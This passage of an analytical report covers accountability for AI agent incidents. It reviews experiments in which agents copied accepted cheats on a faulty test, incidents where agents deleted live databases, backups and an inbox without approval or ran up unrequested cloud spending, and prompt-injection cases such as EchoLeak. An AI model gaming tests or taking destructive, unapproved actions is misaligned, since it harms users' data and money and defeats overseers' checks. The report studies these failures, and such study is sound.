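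Seeing a cheat had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheating agents was 12% after three rounds.

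The experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but they do not show how often it does in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

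Vaid does not discuss legal responsibility, but the findings make it harder to trace a harm to one owner. Suppose agents from several companies work on a shared code repository. Company A's agent cheats, the repository's automatic check accepts the code, and company B's agent copies the method in a product that later fails. A log would correctly identify B's agent as the author. But if B's agent cheats 4% of the time without seeing A's work and 94% of the time after seeing it, about 90 of every 94 such cheats depend on the exposure. Those rates come from one experiment and would differ elsewhere, and they cannot show whether B's agent would have cheated in this case without seeing A's work.

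At least four parties could have prevented the failure. A could have stopped its agent from cheating, B could have checked the code, the developer could have trained the model to report faulty tests, and the repository's operator could have used better checks. That operator does not clearly fit the role of developer, deployer or user of B's agent. Yet most of Vaid's recommendations would fall to the operator, such as accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure warnings reach the team before the system accepts the work. The timing of warnings makes a large difference. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, while 20% copied one with no label.

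Even a party that catches an error can contribute to the harm. Vaid's AI reviewer did its job almost perfectly, but the cheats it rejected stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Leaving them there would not violate a best practice that only tells reviewers to reject bad work. No one has yet tested whether deleting the rejected work would stop the cheats from spreading.

If one company runs all the agents, an outside victim can claim against that company. Assigning responsibility is hardest when the agents have different owners. The EU's rule that a victim can claim in full from any liable company would help if the directive covers the harm. The companies would still have to divide the cost, and in a network where an agent has several cheating neighbours, it may be impossible to tell which neighbour's cheating was decisive.

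### What identifiers and logs can establish

Before anyone can divide responsibility, they have to know whose agent acted. Shavit and colleagues propose giving agents unique identifiers, similar to business registrations. An identifier would name the user and could also list the underlying model and any certifications. Authorities might also trace an agent through a bank account it uses.

Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many circumstances, because a universal requirement could enable harmful surveillance of how people use AI. In high-stakes dealings, such as those involving payments or private data, the other party could refuse to proceed without an identifier. An airline that required an identifier for ticket sales would still not know whether the user wanted the flight.

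Bryan and colleagues also propose identifiers within a system, one for each agent. Engineers can then give each agent its own permissions and keep an audit trail of which component did what. In its 2026 update, Microsoft recommends that in high-risk settings agents prove their identity cryptographically, and that every message between agents carry a verifiable identity claim. An agent that coordinates others should not grant extra permissions to one that merely describes itself as an administrator. These measures mainly target attackers, but they would also help an investigator find out which of a dozen agents deleted a file by mistake.

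An identifier that leads to the user makes the user the first person a victim will find, even if the real cause was a fault in the model or a missing safeguard in the product. This is another way to create a moral crumple zone. Recording the deployer and the model version next to the user would reduce the problem by showing the victim from the start that other parties were involved.

Logs also leave out important facts, such as whether a user who approved a purchase understood it. The model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it acted. In Vaid's experiments, agents often wrote that earlier acceptance made the cheat permissible, but Vaid treats the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat as stronger evidence. A court examining a single incident cannot rerun the agent hundreds of times with a different label, though an expert might be able to if the deployer kept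 the model version, the instructions and everything the agent had read.

Keeping all of that is expensive and raises privacy problems, particularly when the agent has read other people's messages. Shavit and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that supply computing power. Such a company could be partly responsible if it could have stopped an agent that was causing significant, continuing harm but did not. To act in time, it would need to know roughly what its customers' agents are doing, which many customers would not want. A purchase that takes a few seconds would still be finished before the company knew about it.

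## How the same action is classified under each framework

Even with a complete log and a known owner, an investigator has to decide what kind of event a deletion was. Suppose a company sets up an agent to manage its programmers' test data, and an employee asks it to clean up old test records. The agent's login also works on the live database, although its job never requires that access. The agent deletes a table of customer records from the live database without asking, and the company has no backup. Nobody attacked the system, and the log does not show why the agent chose that table.

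### One deletion under nine frameworks

The table applies each framework's definitions to these facts. Some of the labels are debatable, because none of the frameworks discusses this exact case.

| Framework | Label | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | No single class of harm, but underspecification and directness of impact help explain it | The agent chose the table, and its choice took effect at once |
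| Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) | Failure | The result was harmful, with no attacker and no harmful purpose |
| OWASP, list for language-model applications | Excessive agency | The login reached data the job did not require |
| OWASP, list for agents | Identity and privilege abuse, tool misuse, or both | The agent ran a legitimate command through a login that was too powerful |
| Bryan and colleagues (Microsoft) | Excessive agency, provisionally | The log shows neither a misreading nor a wrong priority |
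| GovTech Singapore | Unintended deletion | The agent manages data and deleted some without instruction |
| IMDA | Unauthorised action, and disruption to a connected system | The live table was outside the agent's scope |
| Google DeepMind | Mistake or misalignment | What the model knew, which the log does not show |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Nobody misused the agent |

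The next table changes one fact at a time to show what each label depends on. It covers the five frameworks that are easiest to compare.

| Changed fact | OWASP | Bryan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Excessive agency | Misinterpretation | Failure | Erroneous action | Probably a mistake |
| The employee had forbidden any change to live data | Excessive agency | Prioritisation, if the agent put the clean-up first | Failure | Unauthorised action | Misalignment, if the model knew the table was live |
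| An attacker hid the command in a record | Excessive agency, with prompt injection as the trigger | Prompt injection | Vulnerability | Unauthorised action | Closest to misuse, though the attacker is not the user |
| The job required access to the live table | Excessive agency, if the deletion needed approval | Misinterpretation or prioritisation | Failure | Erroneous action | No change |
| The company had a backup | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

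OWASP's label barely changes because it isn't based on cause, so the company can't use it to decide whether to write clearer instructions, filter hostile text or ask for a better model. Microsoft's labels make it easier to choose a remedy, but someone first has to find out why the agent acted.

Chan and colleagues disagree with Shavit and colleagues' 2023 OpenAI paper about whether an ordinary mistake belongs with an agent's bad choices. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an incident in which a sub-agent running GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the location of the user's home folder incorrectly and then ran a delete command on that folder. A short script written by a person could contain the same error. Chan and colleagues, who separate mistakes and bugs from agency, would have some reason not to count it among the agent's bad choices, although the sub-agent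 chose to run the command. Shavit and colleagues would call it a failure, as they would if an agent deliberately removed files it judged useless. Their category is easier to apply, but it combines faulty file paths, which a programmer can correct, with poor judgement about which files matter, which may recur in a different form.

Much of the disagreement arises because the frameworks classify different aspects of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of why an incident happened from taxonomies of the harm it caused. It concludes that reasonable people may label the same incident differently, and that a database can usefully store several labels. Problems arise when a single list mixes causes and harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of lists that put "dataset bias" (a way harm comes about)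 next to discriminatory outcomes (the harm) and a lack of team diversity (a root cause).

Bryan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by listing effects separately from failure modes. One effect, "impact outside intended environment", applies whether the cause was benign or hostile. A company that recorded both the effect and the failure mode could group the ambiguous, forbidden and attacker-driven deletions together while still distinguishing their causes.

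The backup changes none of the labels, but it can determine whether the deletion counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If the company restored every customer record within minutes, the deletion would fit the database's definition more easily than the OECD's. The EU's AI Act counts disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. A working backup could therefore remove an electricity supplier's duty to report the disruption within two days.

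### What "intent" means for an agent

The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at MIT, lets readers compare the causes of risks across frameworks. It classifies risks by the entity that causes them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, of which 1,480 had enough detail to classify this way.

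Each risk gets exactly one value for each of the three questions. The deleted customer table would most naturally be AI, unintentional and post-deployment, but that depends on which part of the story the coder treats as the cause:

| What the coder treats as the cause | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistook the live table for a test table | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
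| The company gave the agent a login it did not need | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| A vague request combined with an agent that did not ask | Other | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| The agent knew the table was live and deleted it to finish the task | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| An attacker planted the command | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |

Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as one that results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Coders can apply this definition without deciding whether an agent has wishes, but it doesn't specify whose goal and whose expectation count. The employee wanted a tidy test database and did not expect to lose any customers. The agent ran a delete command, so in one sense it expected the table to disappear, but if it believed the table held test data, it did not expect the company to lose live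 customers. The classification therefore depends on whether the coder describes the outcome as "the table disappeared" or "the company lost its customers".

The definition also makes "intentional" much broader than "malicious". In Microsoft's example, an agent deletes old entries to make room for new ones. The deletion is an expected step towards the agent's goal, so someone classifying the risk could reasonably call it intentional. A count of intentional AI risks can therefore include many actions that are not schemes against people.

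It is more practical to ask whether the agent had read anything that identified the table as live. The log can show this, but not whether the model used the information. Wang and colleagues similarly classified incidents using observable evidence rather than inferred intentions. Slattery and colleagues also provide an "Other" value for ambiguous cases and those arising from interaction between people and AI. They acknowledge that many risks come from such interaction, though the frameworks they reviewed rarely explain how.

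### What is known about real incidents

The Replit database deletion of July 2025 is still the best-known case, but an incident from July 2026 is closer to the constructed case. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups recovered only part of the data.

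This is enough to classify the event as excessive agency in OWASP's sense, a failure in OpenAI's and an unintended deletion in GovTech's. Microsoft's taxonomy is harder to apply, even though the cause is known. The agent may have understood the request and been wrong only about which database it was using. Misinterpretation of instructions does not quite cover that, so excessive agency is probably the best category.

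In April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's live database. Wang and colleagues report that it also deleted the backups, and that this took about nine seconds in total. The agent must have had access to both copies, which supports OWASP's label, but the speed and the damage don't show why it issued the command. Press accounts can also misidentify the companies involved. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says Anthropic operated Cursor, but it was the product of a separate company, Anysphere. Someone who relied on that account could easily assign the deployer's responsibilities to the wrong company.

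In a third case, the safety researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted messages from her inbox had told it to wait for her approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, she believed that the agent lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history to save space. From her side, the agent ignored an explicit order. But if she is right about the summary, the order was no longer in the model's input when it deleted the messages, so the fault lies more with the software that made the summary than with how well the model follows instructions.

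*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes a label that does not depend on what the agent understood. A provider would declare in advance which tools are destructive, and any use of one without recorded consent would be a violation. This works well if the agent deletes email through a dedicated tool, but if it uses a general command line, the record may show only that it ran an unapproved command, not which emails it deleted.

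Unrequested spending can be harder to classify than deletion. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and created duplicate services without warning the developer about the price. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30.

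The agent needed permission to create paid services, so its access was not obviously excessive. The developer had asked for a database, but not such an expensive one. Whether OWASP's label applies depends on whether the software should have required approval for the price, while OpenAI's "failure" easily applies. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the expense to a lack of cost awareness, which is plausible but partly a guess, since such public reports often omit the user's exact request.

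Public records usually have such gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events, including both researchers' demonstrations and real harm. The field for the agent's tool access is "unknown" in all 487. Too few sources describe authority or reversibility for the researchers to analyse either. The missing tool-access data is a problem even for OWASP's label, which depends on access.

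### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other fields where accidents can kill. They look for a chain of causes with three kinds of link:

- **System factors** are features that stay the same from one task to the next, such as the model's training, its standing instructions and the software around it.
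- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a tool with too much access or a misleading web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three, and each suggests a different repair. In the inbox case, the summary that lost the instruction would be a system factor, the agent's access to the real inbox would be a contextual factor, and its decision to delete without approval would be a cognitive error.

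To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues recommend collecting three kinds of information. Activity logs should record everything the model received and produced, including its written reasoning and the output of its tools. System documentation should identify the exact version of the model and any recent changes. Tool records should show what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before and after the incident. For the deleted customer table, these records would show whether the agent had seen a warning that the data were live and where its login came from.

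Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs in the incident report and fuller records for investigators on request. How long companies keep the records also matters. Anthropic's default at the time was 30 days, which would have been too short for the developer who discovered the cloud bill after six months, unless a local copy survived. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no data.

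EchoLeak was a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Although it was widely reported, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had recognised them and complied anyway.

### How often people choose the same label

Complete records would not guarantee agreement. Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

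κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Coders who train together can agree closely. Wang and colleagues reported kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 for their failure modes when two of them independently labelled 139 incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas reported 0.93 and 1.00 on two small sets of software problems. But Wang and colleagues' coders had helped write the definitions and revised them more than sixteen times, and Al Hasan and Biswas's annotators had first labelled 100 reports together. A company's safety officer and an outside auditor, working only from a published taxonomy, would probably agree less often.

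Agreement between labellers also depends on what they are asked to classify. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of these episodes. Their labels matched exactly in 79% of cases for the form of the problem, 71% for the severity of the damage, and 65% for the cause. These percentages include agreement by chance.

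*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) also found acceptable agreement on the type of harm in 150 incidents involving children, but only moderate agreement on how the system failed. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled five AI security incidents and scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an agreement index. Language models scored only about 0.55 against the human coders, so automating the labelling would not obviously make it more consistent.

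These results suggest that investigators will disagree more about labels based on cause, such as Microsoft's, than about labels based on what happened. That is a reason to record the event first and the cause separately, with a note on how certain the cause is. None of the studies tested this directly by giving the same incidents to people who used different frameworks.

A list that ignores cause can still produce inconsistent labels if its categories overlap. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, took 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected and classified them again under the 20 candidate categories for the 2026 list. They reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. The sample is small, but Kumar and colleagues also found evidence of overlap in OWASP's list for agents. Of the 451 records they could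 classify with it, 350 received more than one label.

### How a broad definition inflates a count

The choice of definition also affects how common unrequested actions appear to be. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures without an attacker, of which 87 caused real harm. The totals may differ because of where each team searched as well as what it counted. Both teams have a commercial interest in the subject, since Cyera sells data-security software and Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents.

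Even within a single study, a narrower definition gives a much smaller count. Wang and colleagues counted 261 boundary violations, but in only 91 of them was the agent leading the task instead of working under a person's step-by-step direction. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected, and in about 1,640 of them the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. About 90% of all the episodes required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but caused no irreversible damage.

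A vendor that surveyed companies about "unintended actions" could count all of those episodes. Its total would then include both an agent that changed cloud infrastructure without authorisation and one that built an endlessly scrolling list when the developer wanted numbered pages.
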